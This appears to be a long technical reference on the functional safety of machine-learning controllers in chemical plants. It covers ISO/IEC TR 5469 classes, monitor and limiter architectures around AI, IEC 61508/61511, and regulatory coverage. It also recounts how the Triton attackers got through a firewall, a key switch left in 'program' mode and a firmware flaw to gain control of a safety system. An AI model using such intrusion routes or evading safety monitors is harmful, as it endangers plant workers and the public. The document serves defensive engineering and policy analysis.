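ISO/IEC TR 5469 does not forbid learned safety functions. It classifies them by how well engineers know how to check the technology and by what it does in the plant.

Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review under existing functional-safety standards, such as a linear formula whose constants an engineer set by hand. Class II covers AI for which those standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional methods that make up for what the standards lack. For class III, nobody yet knows a sufficient set of methods. One product can contain components from different classes, with its code libraries in class I and its trained network in class II or III.

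The usage levels fit the reactor as follows. The examples are this reference's own.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example on the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, able to make decisions automatically | A network closes the feed valve |
| A2 | In the safety system, unable to make its decisions | A network warns technicians that an SIS sensor is drifting |
| B1 and B2 | Used only to develop the safety system | A program suggests trip temperatures to the designers |
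| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | The learned supervisor |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A sales forecast on a separate computer |

The learned supervisor fits level C almost exactly, because ISO and IEC's example of that level is AI that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. A clamp at 85 °C would not move it to level D, because the supervisor could still cause a runaway from 85 °C with extra feed and warm water. It would therefore still affect how often the SIS has to act.

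The classification table allows only offline learning, during development, for every level from A1 to C, so a supervisor that adjusted its own weights while running the reactor would fall outside the scheme. The cyber agencies' advice to update models continuously is compatible with this only if it means retraining offline and testing each version before use.

The table also gives no accepted method for class III technology at level C, even though the supervisor is outside the SIS. Process engineers are less strict about this. Under IEC 61511, an owner can assume that the supervisor will fail every year and build a safety function reliable enough to handle those failures.

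The learned trip is at level A1, but its class is harder to determine. TR 5469 has two worked examples, a camera system in a car and a warehouse robot that stops when something is too close. Both are level A1 and class II. In the robot, a network turns camera images into a map of distances, and ordinary software checks the map and stops the motor. The developers have to define a correct distance, decide which scenes to test and set a rule for when testing is complete.

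The reactor's network should be easier to specify because it interprets ten readings instead of an image. If chemists understand the reaction well, they can calculate which combinations of readings are dangerous and test the network against them, so class II seems attainable. If nobody can state what a dangerous build-up looks like, there is nothing to test against and the trip belongs in class III. Training the network to find the danger from the data would not change this, because nobody could verify that it had done so.

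### Conventional software around a learned one

ISO and IEC consider a robust architecture preferable to improving the quality of the AI alone. They describe three arrangements, which developers can combine.

In one arrangement, a monitor checks the network and switches to a simpler backup, such as an ordinary controller or a shutdown, when something appears wrong. The monitor has to switch while the backup can still reach a safe state. On the reactor, switching to full cooling at 95 °C would be too late, because full cooling cannot stop the temperature from rising once it passes about 93 °C.

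In another arrangement, conventional software limits what the network may do, just as the clamp and the safety filter limit the supervisor. TR 5469 warns that very tight limits make the AI behave like the limiter, so the owner gains nothing from having the AI.

Developers can also run several networks and combine their outputs by voting. If two networks each miss 1% of demands independently, both miss the same demand once in 10,000 demands. If half of one network's misses coincide with the other's, both miss once in 200 demands. ISO and IEC therefore recommend using different teams, training data and sensors for each network, but this would not help if every team had overlooked the same reaction.

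Myklebust and colleagues extend the scheme for AI inside a safety function by separating the monitor from the supervisor and adding a component for updating the AI. They want the supervisor to be a person. A person could sensibly approve new weights or decide when to take the network out of service, but nobody could check each trip, because the reactor can go from alarm to trip in six minutes.

For the reactor there is a simpler arrangement. The network may close the feed early, but it can never delay or cancel the fixed trip at 100 °C:

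close the feed if the network detects a build-up, or if the temperature reaches 100 °C.

If the network misses a build-up, the reactor is no worse protected than before. ISO and IEC assign level C to AI that clearly adds risk reduction and whose failure is not critical to keeping the risk acceptable. To stay at level C, the network should run outside the SIS and close a separate feed valve, so that a fault in the network cannot stop the fixed trip from working. The owner should also claim no credit for the network in the layer of protection analysis (LOPA).

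False trips are the main drawback. A network that decides once a minute and wrongly closes the feed once in 10,000 decisions would cause a false trip about once a week. Each one requires a restart, which can itself be dangerous, as the explosion at Moerdijk showed.

If the network could instead override the trip, for example because it classified a reading of 100 °C as a sensor fault, any of its errors could disable the protection. That design would need all the evidence that is hard to produce for learned software. It is also close to the AI fault correction that the 2010 edition discourages at SIL 2.

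### Criticism of TR 5469

Peter Ladkin, a safety specialist at the German firm Causalis, argues that TR 5469 does not fit learned controllers at all. According to the passage he quotes, an AI system consists of a model, which holds knowledge, and an algorithm, which consults the model to produce output such as a prediction. The algorithm "does not play a functional safety role", and engineers can check it much like other software.

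Ladkin's counterexample is adaptive control, in which a network adjusts the commands to a machine as conditions change. In one NASA project, a network turned an airline crew's ordinary steering inputs into changes in engine thrust, so that the crew could fly without working control surfaces. The network was trained beforehand but also kept learning in flight. Such a network outputs commands, and a wrong command can cause harm directly. Ladkin concludes that TR 5469 does not adequately address the functional safety of adaptive controllers.

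The description that Ladkin criticises fits a reactor supervisor fairly well if its network only predicts temperatures and ordinary code searches for the best setpoint, but it does not fit a program that moves valves directly, like the one at ENEOS Materials.

However, part of the objection seems to concern wording that differs from the published text. In the 2024 version, ISO and IEC distinguish a model from its parameters. They compare the model without its parameters to a software library, and state that the parameters often contain knowledge related to the system's safety objective. This description also fits a controller, whose weights determine how far the valve moves. Ladkin also acknowledges that a prediction is only one example of an output.

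Ladkin's point about feedback is stronger. The published diagram of an AI system omits the feedback loops of AI that changes its surroundings, according to a note under it. Each setpoint the supervisor writes affects the temperatures it reads next, so checking its outputs against old records tests only part of its behaviour. ISO and IEC do discuss feedback control in the part on safe limits, so Ladkin's conclusion is too strong for a controller with frozen weights. He is right in practice about a controller that keeps learning, because the classification table excludes it at every level that can affect safety. The committee does not seem to have published a reply.

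KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, an article from a German commission on workplace safety and standards, criticises an earlier draft of the report on other grounds. The classes depend on whether a technology complies with safety standards, not on its features, even though the report was written because suitable standards are lacking. The usage levels ignore how dangerous the whole system is, so a trip on a small mixer and a trip on a reactor that could rupture are both at level A1.

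The published definitions still have both problems. An owner can't look up a network's class and can learn it only by trying to assemble enough methods to check the network. The scheme is more useful for separating roles, such as supervisor and trip, than for deciding whether a particular network is good enough.

### The third edition and its missing companion

IEC's final vote on the third edition of IEC 61508 closed on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association, a British industry group, lists early 2027 as the expected publication date on its *Standards Development* page, so the 2010 edition was still the published one in early December 2026.

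The new edition will not contain a complete method for learned software. In its summary of changes to Part 1, IEC lists a clarification of the scope on AI and "further references to external guidance". In Part 3, IEC puts guidance on data-driven systems in a separate annex from the guidance on configuration data and restricted programming languages. It also adds requirements on regression testing, which checks that a change has not broken something that used to work. Regression testing would suit a retrained network, although IEC does not present it as a measure for AI.

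The 2025 draft was more specific. The scope of Part 1 covered class I software, and class II software together with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440, but did not mention class III. The matching clause in the draft of Part 3 was garbled, and named classes II and III without stating what applied to them.

A note in the draft of Part 1 also allowed hardware to have a SIL whatever class of software it runs. A vendor could then truthfully advertise a SIL 2 computer running a class III network. The SIL would describe how rarely the computer breaks down, but a buyer could easily mistake it for a rating of the network's decisions.

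IEC's summary of the final text mentions neither class II nor TS 22440. The final text may still contain the clause, since a summary leaves things out, or the committee may have weakened it to a reference to outside guidance. Under the draft wording, a company that wants to sell a learned trip would have to meet TS 22440, while a reference would leave it more freedom to choose its own methods.

TS 22440 appears to be unfinished. ISO/IEC plans three parts and registered the first as a new project in May 2024. According to the project entry for DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the planned German version, the first part will contain requirements for AI inside safety functions, for conventional safety functions that protect against AI, and for AI used in development. The second part will give guidance. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes a joint working group of AI and functional-safety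 experts. The third part will contain examples, and a round of committee voting and comments on it closed on 10 April 2026.

Once complete, the specification may matter more than its formal status suggests. Myklebust and colleagues expect certification bodies to "require" technical reports and specifications on AI, and Ladkin points out that courts treat even purely informative IEC documents as evidence of good practice.

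The reactor's owner works mainly to IEC 61511, whose current edition dates from 2016. The package that standards shops sell as "IEC 61511:2026" bundles the existing parts. IEC has a maintenance team for the standard, in which Lundteigen was active in 2024, so a new edition will presumably follow eventually. Until then, an owner who wants a learned component to perform a trip has to combine a 2016 standard that doesn't cover model training, a 2010 standard with one row on AI, and a technical report that contains no requirements.

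### What the cyber agencies could have cited

No finished functional-safety method for learned software existed when CISA and its partners issued the joint guidance in December 2025, so they could not have referred owners to one. A year later, there is still none. Their complaint that current AI standards mostly suit office IT was fair for safety functions.

Methods for containing a learned program already existed. IEC 61511 had long required a separate safety instrumented system, and ISO and IEC had published architectures for supervising AI with conventional software 23 months before the agencies' guidance. The agencies recommended failsafe mechanisms but cited neither document.

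The usage levels would also have clarified the agencies' advice against using language models for "safety decisions". If the phrase means level A1, the advice rules out using a language model to operate the trip. If it includes level C, the advice also rules out using one to choose the reactor's setpoint.

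## Where security and safety measures support or obstruct each other

Engineers can verify a shutdown trip fixed at 100 °C far more easily than a neural network, but the trip protects the reactor only if nobody has reprogrammed it. This vulnerability is the best argument for treating AI in plants as a security matter first. A hazard analysis assigns each safeguard a probability of failure on demand (PFD), and an intruder who reaches the safety instrumented system (SIS) can raise that probability to 1.

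### The Triton attack of 2017

Attackers tried to do this at a Saudi petrochemical plant. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *The Inside Story Of The World's Most Dangerous Malware*, an excerpt from an E&E News article, names the plant as Petro Rabigh on the Red Sea, but Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study*, a study for MITRE, that nobody had confidently identified the victim. The US government blames a Russian state research institute for the attack.

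The attackers had been in the corporate network for at least a year before they reached the SIS. E&E News reports that they got in through a badly configured firewall. They then moved through the OT networks to the safety controllers, which were Triconex units made by Schneider Electric. According to Jeffries and colleagues, the owner had not properly separated the safety network from the rest.

Each controller had a physical key switch that, in "run" mode, would have blocked changes to the controller's logic. Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017), an early analysis by an industrial security firm, reports that the switch was in "program" mode while the plant was running. The attackers disguised their malware, now usually called Triton, as Schneider's program for reading SIS logs. They used a firmware flaw to gain full privileges on the controller and changed the firmware in memory. According to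 the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), this design gave them complete remote control of the SIS.

The attackers never got to use it because bugs in the malware caused an anomaly. Several controllers detected the anomaly and the plant shut down automatically, first in June and again in August. On the evening of 4 August, two emergency shutdown systems took part of the complex offline while the control room engineers saw nothing unusual. An article reposted by InfoSec News says the first outage was put down to a mechanical fault, and the owners called in investigators only after the second.

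The attackers later broke into a file server to learn how the plant had responded. The US Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* adds that, according to an indictment, they researched similar American refineries in 2018 and tried unsuccessfully to hack the company that owned them. Attackers can learn from a failed attempt and choose another target, which distinguishes them from mechanical faults such as a corroded valve stem.

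### What the independence assumption left out

Triconex controllers have three processors that run the same logic and vote on each output. If one processor's result differs from the other two, the controller takes that processor out of service. This works well against a random fault in one processor, but if an attacker loads the same altered logic into all three, they will produce the same wrong output and the vote will not detect it.

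The same problem affects the layer of protection analysis (LOPA). With conventional control, the reactor's figures gave 0.1 × 0.005 × 0.01 = 5 × 10⁻⁶ ruptures a year, half of what the company tolerates. Now suppose that an intruder disables the safety function and then writes a setpoint of 95 °C. Only the relief valve is left, with a PFD of 0.01. To stay within the other half of the company's limit, such attacks would have to succeed less often than

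5 × 10⁻⁶ / 0.01 = 5 × 10⁻⁴ times a year,

or once in 2,000 years. A better safety function would hardly change this, because the attacker has switched it off.

An intruder can create danger without changing the setpoint. If the safety function is silently disabled for six months, the chance that the reactor needs it in that time is about 5% with conventional control and 22% with the learned supervisor, with its 0.5 dangerous excursions a year. The supervisor's own mistakes therefore make a hidden attack on the SIS more dangerous, and a security programme that ignores those mistakes underestimates what an intruder can achieve.

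Dragos argues against treating every SIS breach as a near-disaster. Causing physical damage requires detailed knowledge of the process, including where no mechanical safeguard would intervene, and an attacker probably can't learn all of this over a network. Dragos considers a forced shutdown much easier to cause and more likely. A breached SIS can also remain safe if it still performs its function or fails to a safe state, as the one at the Saudi plant did. But that outcome depended on the attackers' programming errors, which no owner should count on.

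Jeffries and colleagues recommend relief valves, dikes and safety logic built from relays because these give an attacker much less to reprogram. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) recommends similar measures for a different reason. Its *Control systems* lists diverse technology, such as relief valves, and physical separation as ways to prevent one cause from disabling several safeguards. The reactor's relief valve can protect against a runaway caused by either an attacker or a fouled sensor, if the valve is large enough.

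### Measures that serve both purposes

The key switch on Schneider's Triconex controllers supports both safety and security. Long before the Triton malware, customers needed it to stop engineers from accidentally changing a running safety program. It also blocks malware. ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)*, a US government advisory, states that Triton needed both access to the safety network and a key in the "program" position. The FBI recommends an alarm whenever the key is in that position and formal change management for moving it.

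Network separation also helps with both problems, because it keeps an intruder on the control network away from the SIS and prevents a faulty supervisor from flooding the safety controllers with messages. Dragos describes a firewall that lets the control system read SIS data but not write to it. The FBI prefers a one-way gateway, hardware that passes data in only one direction. With either, the owner could still compare the SIS temperature with the ordinary sensor's. A completely separate safety network is more secure, but Dragos notes that ordinary control then loses access to useful sensor data.

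On the reactor, the other shared measures might work like this:

| Measure | Against an intruder | Against ordinary failure |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the cooling-water reading with a second sensor | May reveal a falsified value | May reveal a fouled sensor |
| Log inputs, setpoints, clamp actions and model version | Helps to trace what the intruder changed | Shows which conditions led to a bad setpoint |
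| Keep signed copies of the weights and limits | Reveals tampering | Reveals that someone installed the wrong version |
| Return to a fixed setpoint under conventional control | Removes a compromised supervisor | Removes a mistaken one |

Logging and signing still need to be set up differently for security and safety. A security team may keep only login records and network traffic, while a process engineer needs the water temperature and valve opening at each decision. A signature proves only that the owner approved the model's weights, not that the model is safe to use.

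Some recent evidence supports keeping a manual fallback. *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (Ginter, Hale and Walhof, 2026) describes attacks that twice disabled Russia's systems for tracking animal products. Some meat plants switched to printed certificates and kept working. Others had automated so much that they had no manual alternative, and processing stopped for days. A software fault in the tracking system could also have stopped these plants.

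### One wrong reading with two causes

Suppose the reactor's cooling water is at 28 °C but the supervisor receives a reading of 20 °C, either because deposits and a bad calibration have affected the sensor or because an intruder has replaced the value on its way to the controller. The supervisor chooses the same setpoint, 84 °C, in both cases. At that setpoint, a given flow of water removes 12.5% less heat than it would at 20 °C, because the temperature difference between the reactor and the water is 56 degrees instead of 64.

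False inputs from attackers are a practical problem. Ginter and colleagues report that false position signals caused two ships to run aground. They advise designers to expect that any external input could fail or be falsified.

In both cases, the operator first switches off the supervisor, returns the reactor to 80 °C and cuts the feed. A technician can then measure the water with a handheld thermometer and the signal at the sensor's terminals. If the terminals also indicate 20 °C, the sensor is probably at fault, although someone may have changed its settings. If they indicate 28 °C, something further along has altered the value, which could be an intruder or a scaling error in the controller.

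| | Fouled sensor | Falsified reading |
|---|---|---|
| What to look for | Deposits, damage, lost calibration | How the intruder got in, and what else has changed |
| Equipment | Clean or replace the sensor and recalibrate it | Copy logs and memory before resetting anything |
| Other readings | Check sensors in the same water | Trust none that share the network until someone checks them on site |
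| Before restarting the supervisor | Confirm the reading and rerun the tests | Also compare weights, limits, alarms and SIS logic with trusted copies |

In both cases, the owner should remove the false readings from any data used for retraining.

Mistaking an attack for a fault, or a fault for an attack, can be harmful. If a technician replaces a sensor while an intruder is falsifying its signal, the new sensor will appear to have the same fault, and the intruder gets more time. Similarly, in the Triton attack, the plant's main support for its safety system did not at first recognise the failures as a security problem. Jeffries and colleagues conclude that operators need training to recognise possible attacks when they deal with faults.

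An owner who called in investigators for every odd reading would soon stop. If sensors on the reactor foul twice a year and an intruder falsifies a reading once a century, an attack causes only about one bad reading in 200. It is more practical to check the reading with a handheld thermometer first, and to call the security team when the terminals and the controller disagree, when a repaired fault returns, or when the safety instrumented system (SIS) trips for no physical reason.

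### Patches, passwords and shutdowns

Security teams want to install patches quickly, while safety engineers want to keep the configuration they tested. Schneider released a corrected controller version in June 2018, about ten months after the second shutdown. The FBI reported in March 2022 that older versions were still in use. Plants may have kept them because, as Ginter and colleagues point out, every change to an industrial operation risks introducing an error, and plants can make changes only at long intervals.

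Neither security nor safety should automatically take priority. A controller with its key in "run" and no outside connection may be safer left unpatched for six months than patched overnight without testing. The same controller needs immediate attention if it is on a shared network with its key in "program". A patch to the library that runs the learned supervisor's neural network can slightly change its outputs even if the weights stay the same, so the owner should repeat the stored tests for warm water and a fouled jacket, as after retraining.

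Access control creates a similar conflict. Dragos found that safety-controller projects typically contained two built-in accounts that the user could not control. They were meant to guarantee an administrator access during an emergency, but a moderately skilled attacker could find and use them. Newer Triconex models have no such accounts and require the controller and the connecting computer to authenticate each other. However, an expired certificate could then lock out an engineer during an emergency.

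The reactor's owner can avoid most of this conflict by treating protective actions differently from other commands. Anyone in the control room should be able to close the feed valve by pressing a wired button, without a password. Raising the trip temperature should require a login, the physical key and a second person. Which actions are protective depends on the process. A button that closed the cooling valve, for example, would need restrictions as strict as those on the trip setting.

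The hardest choice may be whether to shut down. Safety systems favour a shutdown when something is wrong, which an attacker who only wants to stop production can exploit. According to Dragos, the attacker could cause a false trip or make a small unexplained change so that operators no longer trust the safety instrumented system (SIS). Many owners also shut down a plant as a precaution during an attack on their office computers. Ginter and colleagues estimate that such shutdowns historically accounted for about 30% of the attacks with physical effects.

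Jeffries and colleagues suggest that extra layers of protection can let an owner keep operating while engineers restore the SIS. For the reactor, a careful shutdown is the better choice, even though stopping and restarting bring their own hazards. With the safety function out of service, the expected rupture rate is 0.1 × 0.01 = 10⁻³ a year, so one week of operation carries as much risk as about two years at the tolerable rate. With the learned supervisor still running, one week carries as much as almost ten years.

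Shutting down as a precaution may be the wrong choice for a heating or water utility. In December 2025, attackers damaged control equipment at more than 30 Polish wind and solar sites and also reached a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. Heat and power continued to flow. Shutting that plant down in midwinter could have hurt more people than the attack did.

### How the standards divide the subject

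The draft scope of the third edition of IEC 61508 limits the standard's requirements on malicious action to the hazard and risk analysis. For other security matters, it refers readers to the IEC 62443 series on the security of industrial control systems and the ISO/IEC 27000 family on information security. For coordinating safety and security, it refers them to IEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019), known as TR 63069, a technical report on applying IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 together.

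For process plants, clause 8.2.4 of IEC 61511 already requires a security risk assessment of the safety instrumented system (SIS) and the devices connected to it. This includes the learned supervisor if it exchanges data with the SIS. The assessment has to describe the threats, their possible consequences and likelihood, and the measures against them. It covers unintended events caused by human error as well as deliberate attacks, so it should include the possibility that someone leaves a key in "program" mode by mistake. A separate design clause requires the SIS to withstand the risks that the assessment identifies.

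The two families of standards also use scales that look alike but measure different things. Each safety integrity level (SIL) corresponds to a range of failure probabilities. IEC 62443 has four security levels, defined by the attacker's means, skills and motivation. Security level 2 covers deliberate attacks by simple means with few resources, and level 4 covers sophisticated attacks with extensive resources. A security level cannot replace a probability of failure on demand (PFD) in a layer of protection analysis (LOPA), because it describes the kind of attacker a system should resist, not how often one will succeed.

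Separating security from safety in the standards is reasonable, since security methods change faster than a standard that IEC last revised in 2010, but it works less well when the two conflict. A plant can have one team that follows IEC 62443 and another that follows IEC 61511, and neither may have the authority to decide whether a security patch can wait. IEC TR 63069 addresses coordination, but as a technical report it contains only guidance, not requirements.

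### What the records of harm count

HSE's *Out of control* (2003), the best-known study of why control systems fail, keeps the 1995 edition's analysis of 34 incidents. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* (2004) gives the percentage of incidents due to each primary cause, and the incident counts below are calculated from those percentages.

| Stage at which the primary cause arose | Share | Incidents |
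|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

In about two-thirds of the 34 incidents HSE studied, the failure was built in before the equipment entered service. This supports safety engineers' instinct to start with what a system must do. Seven incidents followed later changes, which is a reason to be careful with both patches and retraining. But the sample is small, and HSE used it to show that straightforward precautions could have prevented failures, so the proportions may not hold for industry as a whole. *Learning from incidents* (2002), written for HSE, described plans for a successor to the study with more incidents, but the study's 2003 edition still used the original 34.

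The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) has a much larger and more recent record. CSB's *Incident Report Rule Form* explains that owners must report an accidental release of a regulated or extremely hazardous substance if it causes a death, a serious injury or substantial property damage. Painting & Coating Industry's *Reported Chemical Accidents Rise 60% Since 2021* (2026) counted 133 such events in 2025, up from 83 in 2021. Of the 2025 events, 91 caused a death or serious injury.

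The database doesn't show how many of these events involved a control system, but many clearly had other causes. CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Releases Volume 4 of Incident Reports* (2026) describes two incidents in which a better controller or firewall would have made little difference. Contractors at a California refinery opened a flange on the wrong pipe, starting a fire that caused about $924 million in damage, and a worker at a Texas plant took apart a chlorine system that was still in use.

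Ginter and colleagues counted 57 cyberattacks worldwide in 2025 that had physical effects, down from 76 in 2024. They publish their list, so others can check it. Two of the three authors work for an incident database, and the third works for Waterfall, which sells one-way gateways of the kind their report recommends. Peterson (2026), in *Number of Cyber Incidents With a Physical Impact Down in 2025*, praises the data but objects to the report's statement that attacks by states and hacktivists doubled. The combined total rose from 7 to 14, but attacks by states alone fell from 6 to 3. He also notes that 23 of the 57 attacks were ransomware.

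It would be easy to set 133 chemical accidents beside 57 cyberattacks and conclude that ordinary failures are the larger problem. The counts can't support that:

| | HSE | CSB | Ginter and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 34 selected incidents | 133 in 2025 | 57 in 2025 |
| Where | Various industries | Sites in the United States | Factories, transport and infrastructure worldwide |
| What qualifies | A failure of a control system | A hazardous release with serious harm | A deliberate attack that at least delays production |
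| What it leaves out | Later control technology | Dangerous excursions without a release | Near misses and attacks that nobody made public |

The third column includes attacks that encrypt a carmaker's office computers and stop its assembly lines, but none of the columns includes a learned supervisor that heats the reactor to 99 °C. Only seven of the 57 attacks affected oil and gas, water, electricity, or metals and mining, and the Polish attack isn't counted because the power stayed on. None of the three sources gives the number of plants or operating hours behind its figures, so they don't provide a failure rate.

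Learned controllers hardly appear in the public record. HSE's cases are too old to include them, and the other two counts don't list events involving them separately. There seems to be no published case of a serious process accident caused by a learned controller. This is only mildly reassuring, because few plants let such programs write setpoints or move valves, and owners usually don't publish excursions that the SIS stops in time.

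Past attack rates are also a poor guide to future ones. The Triton attackers spent over a year on one plant, and Dragos considered the effort of adapting the malware to each new target the main obstacle to repeating the attack. The AI-written scripts used against Siemens controllers in 2026 suggest that AI could remove some of that work. Recorded attacks fell by a quarter in 2025, but Ginter and colleagues expect them to rise again in 2026 and 2027.

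Even if attackers did not get faster, an owner could not confirm that the reactor stays within its allowance of one successful attack in 2,000 years. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 6,000 reactor-years without a successful attack. If attackers get faster during that time, the earlier years provide little evidence about the risk in later ones.

The worst-case assumption from the reactor's HAZOP is also useful for security, because the hazard team can use it without estimating how often attacks occur. The team can suppose that every programmable device on the reactor is wrong at once, then check whether the relief valve is large enough and whether someone can still close the feed by hand. Ginter and colleagues describe a public database of engineered protections like these from the Cyber-Informed Engineering initiative, which tries to design out the consequences of an attack.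 A relief valve chosen this way would also protect the reactor if the supervisor and the SIS failed together for reasons other than an attack.

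## Which authorities cover failures that involve no attack

A hazard team can easily ask what would happen if every programmable device at a plant were wrong at once, but the law does not require every critical infrastructure operator to have such a team. This weakens the best defence of the joint guidance, which is that cyber agencies can concentrate on attackers because other authorities deal with accidents.

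The guidance offers some support for this defence. CISA and its partners tell operators to add the AI's failure states to their existing functional-safety processes and to keep checking that AI systems meet safety regulations.

The defence works only if the operator has a functional-safety process and someone applies it to the AI. The key people CISA lists for governing AI in OT are senior leaders (including the chief executive and the chief information security officer), experts in OT, IT and AI, and cybersecurity teams. A process-safety engineer could count as an OT expert, but the list has no separate entry for safety staff as it does for security staff.

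### Which plants US process-safety law covers

The two most important federal rules come from OSHA and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). OSHA's process safety management rule protects workers. Congress separately directed the EPA to list dangerous chemicals and require risk management plans, according to OSHA's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals (§1926.64)*.

Whether each rule applies depends on the quantity of the chemical. OSHA's rule covers any process that holds a listed chemical at or above a threshold, according to OSHAcademy's training course *736 Introduction to Process Safety Management*. For chlorine, the threshold is 1,500 pounds (680 kg) under OSHA's rule and 2,500 pounds (1,134 kg) under EPA's. OSHA's rule also covers 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more of flammable gas or liquid in one place, with some exceptions.

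OSHA's rule would therefore generally cover a reactor with 5 tonnes of flammable solvent, but not one with 4 tonnes unless it also held a listed chemical. A runaway reaction in the smaller batch could be almost as violent. In 2002, the US Chemical Safety Board studied 167 serious accidents with reactive chemicals and found that more than half involved chemicals that neither rule covered.

OSHA's rule, published in the US government's online code of regulations (eCFR), does not name IEC 61511 but requires employers to document that their equipment complies with "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices". In March 2000, OSHA's *Compliance with PSM and ANSI/ISA-S84.01 for safety instrumented systems* applied this requirement to S84.01, then the International Society of Automation (ISA) standard for safety instrumented systems. OSHA considers an employer compliant if it commits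 to S84.01 in writing and meets both that standard and OSHA's own requirements for those systems.

ISA later adopted a modified version of IEC 61511 as its 2004 standard. Control Global reported that Richard Fairfax, OSHA's director of enforcement programmes, recognised this version as good engineering practice too. An owner may still follow a different recognised practice but must be able to defend the choice to an inspector.

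OSHA's endorsement covers only the safety instrumented system (SIS). The learned supervisor belongs to the basic process control system (BPCS) and comes under other parts of the rule. The owner's hazard analysis must consider what would happen if controls failed for any reason, and changes to the supervisor go through management of change. The agencies' defence therefore largely holds at a covered chemical plant, where the owner knows which "existing functional safety" processes CISA means and an inspector can ask to see them.

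### Water and electricity operators

Cities and counties run most of the large US water utilities. Federal workplace-safety law does not treat state and local governments as employers, so OSHA's rule applies to a city's treatment works only if the state runs its own workplace-safety programme, as about half the states do. EPA's rule has no such exception, but it places many public utilities in a less strict tier that requires a hazard review but not a management-of-change procedure.

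A utility can be covered by neither rule. For example, a city in a state without its own programme might keep one standard container of chlorine, which holds 2,000 pounds. That exceeds OSHA's threshold, but OSHA's rule does not apply to the city. EPA's rule applies to cities, but only above a threshold higher than 2,000 pounds. The city still has a general duty under the Clean Air Act to prevent dangerous releases, but it does not have to do the analysis that either rule would require.

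Both rules also deal with chemicals that escape, catch fire or explode. A learned controller that puts too much chlorine into drinking water, or lets a reservoir run empty overnight, does not cause that kind of accident. A separate law requires water utilities serving more than 3,300 people to assess the risks from malevolent acts and natural hazards, and the resilience of their equipment and automated systems. A badly trained controller fits neither risk category, so a utility could include it under resilience but might leave it out if the assessment is rushed.

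The missing analysis can be simple. Suppose a utility normally adds 2 mg of chlorine to each litre of water and never wants to exceed 4 mg, but its dosing pump can deliver five times the usual amount. If a controller ran the pump at full speed, the dose would rise to 10 mg. A smaller pump that can deliver only 1.75 times the usual amount would limit the dose to 3.5 mg.

If the water flow then halved while the smaller pump ran at full speed, the dose would double to 7 mg. The utility therefore also needs a conventional interlock that stops the pump when the flow drops. An engineer could work this out in an afternoon, and the smaller pump and interlock would also help against an intruder. CISA's advice to set thresholds for safe behaviour does not describe these steps.

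It is unclear how many water utilities carry out such studies voluntarily. The SANS survey asked water utilities whether they could manage without their usual controls. Their answers do not show whether any of them had worked out what harm a controller could do before the utility stopped using it.

Owners of equipment on the North American high-voltage grid must follow the standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). Some of these standards concern cybersecurity. Others require owners to maintain protective relays, which disconnect faulty equipment, and to investigate when a relay operates wrongly, whether or not an attacker was involved.

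NERC's standards serve much the same purpose as the testing and demand records in IEC 61511, but they do not use safety integrity levels and generally do not cover local distribution networks. OSHA's process safety management rule exempts hydrocarbon fuel that a site burns only for its own use, so it may not cover a power station's gas-fired boiler. An electricity operator may therefore have a strong protection department but never have done a layer of protection analysis (LOPA).

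### What the nuclear regulators ask for

Nuclear safety regulators in three of the seven countries behind the joint guidance had already written about AI. Canada's CNSC, the UK's ONR and the US NRC jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* in 2024, 15 months before the cyber agencies' guidance came out.

The regulators first sort each use of AI by how seriously its failure could affect safety or security and by how much the AI does without people. On the chemical reactor, failure could have serious consequences whether the program recommends 84 °C to an operator or writes the setpoint itself. The regulators would want a robust way to verify the recommendation, despite the program's low autonomy, because a hidden error could still do harm. A program that writes the setpoint would have high autonomy, so it would have to work properly,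 or a more robust system would have to contain its failures.

One of the nuclear regulators' examples closely resembles CISA's fictional generator. An AI system studies maintenance data at a nuclear power station and recommends less maintenance on the turbine. The turbine then trips more often, each trip can shut down the reactor, and the reactor's protection system has to act more often. CISA listed only premature replacement as the risk in its own maintenance example, while the nuclear regulators traced the effects of the error to the safety system, even though the AI controlled no equipment.

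CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC recommend using the simplest technology that will do the job, limiting the AI's inputs and outputs with conventional systems, and having several independent layers of protection. If every output within the limits is safe, safety can depend on the limits rather than on the AI. The clamp and the separate SIS on the chemical reactor follow the same approach.

The regulators also ask how control passes from the AI to a person and when it may go back to the AI. CISA covers bypassing or replacing the AI but not returning control to it. An operator who switches off the AI supervisor because the cooling water is warm needs to know whether it can resume as soon as the water cools or only after someone has checked the model.

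The regulators write that nobody can yet quantify how likely an AI component is to fail, and that testing alone cannot give significant assurance for most AI systems. Taken literally, the first claim goes too far, because 299 test demands without a failure do limit the probability of failure on demand (PFD) for a fixed mix of conditions. But that limit is weak evidence of how the component will perform in different conditions, such as next summer's, so the regulators sensibly conclude that dependability should come from the architecture around the AI.

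They accept that some uses of AI may be justified. Their example is a robot that replaces a worker's hands in a glove box, a sealed container for handling radioactive material. If the risk of the robot damaging the box is negligible, the lower radiation dose to workers may justify using it. They say AI would be very hard to justify where a failure would have very serious consequences that no conventional system could prevent.

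To choose standards, the regulators suggest a gap analysis, in which the operator identifies the existing standards that apply, finds where they do not fit the AI, and covers those gaps with other measures. The regulators' annex includes IEC 61508 and its nuclear counterpart, IEC 61513, and they list a cybersecurity guide by NSA and its partners as further reading. CISA did not include the nuclear paper in its list of further resources, although the paper would have supplied much of the missing material on architecture.

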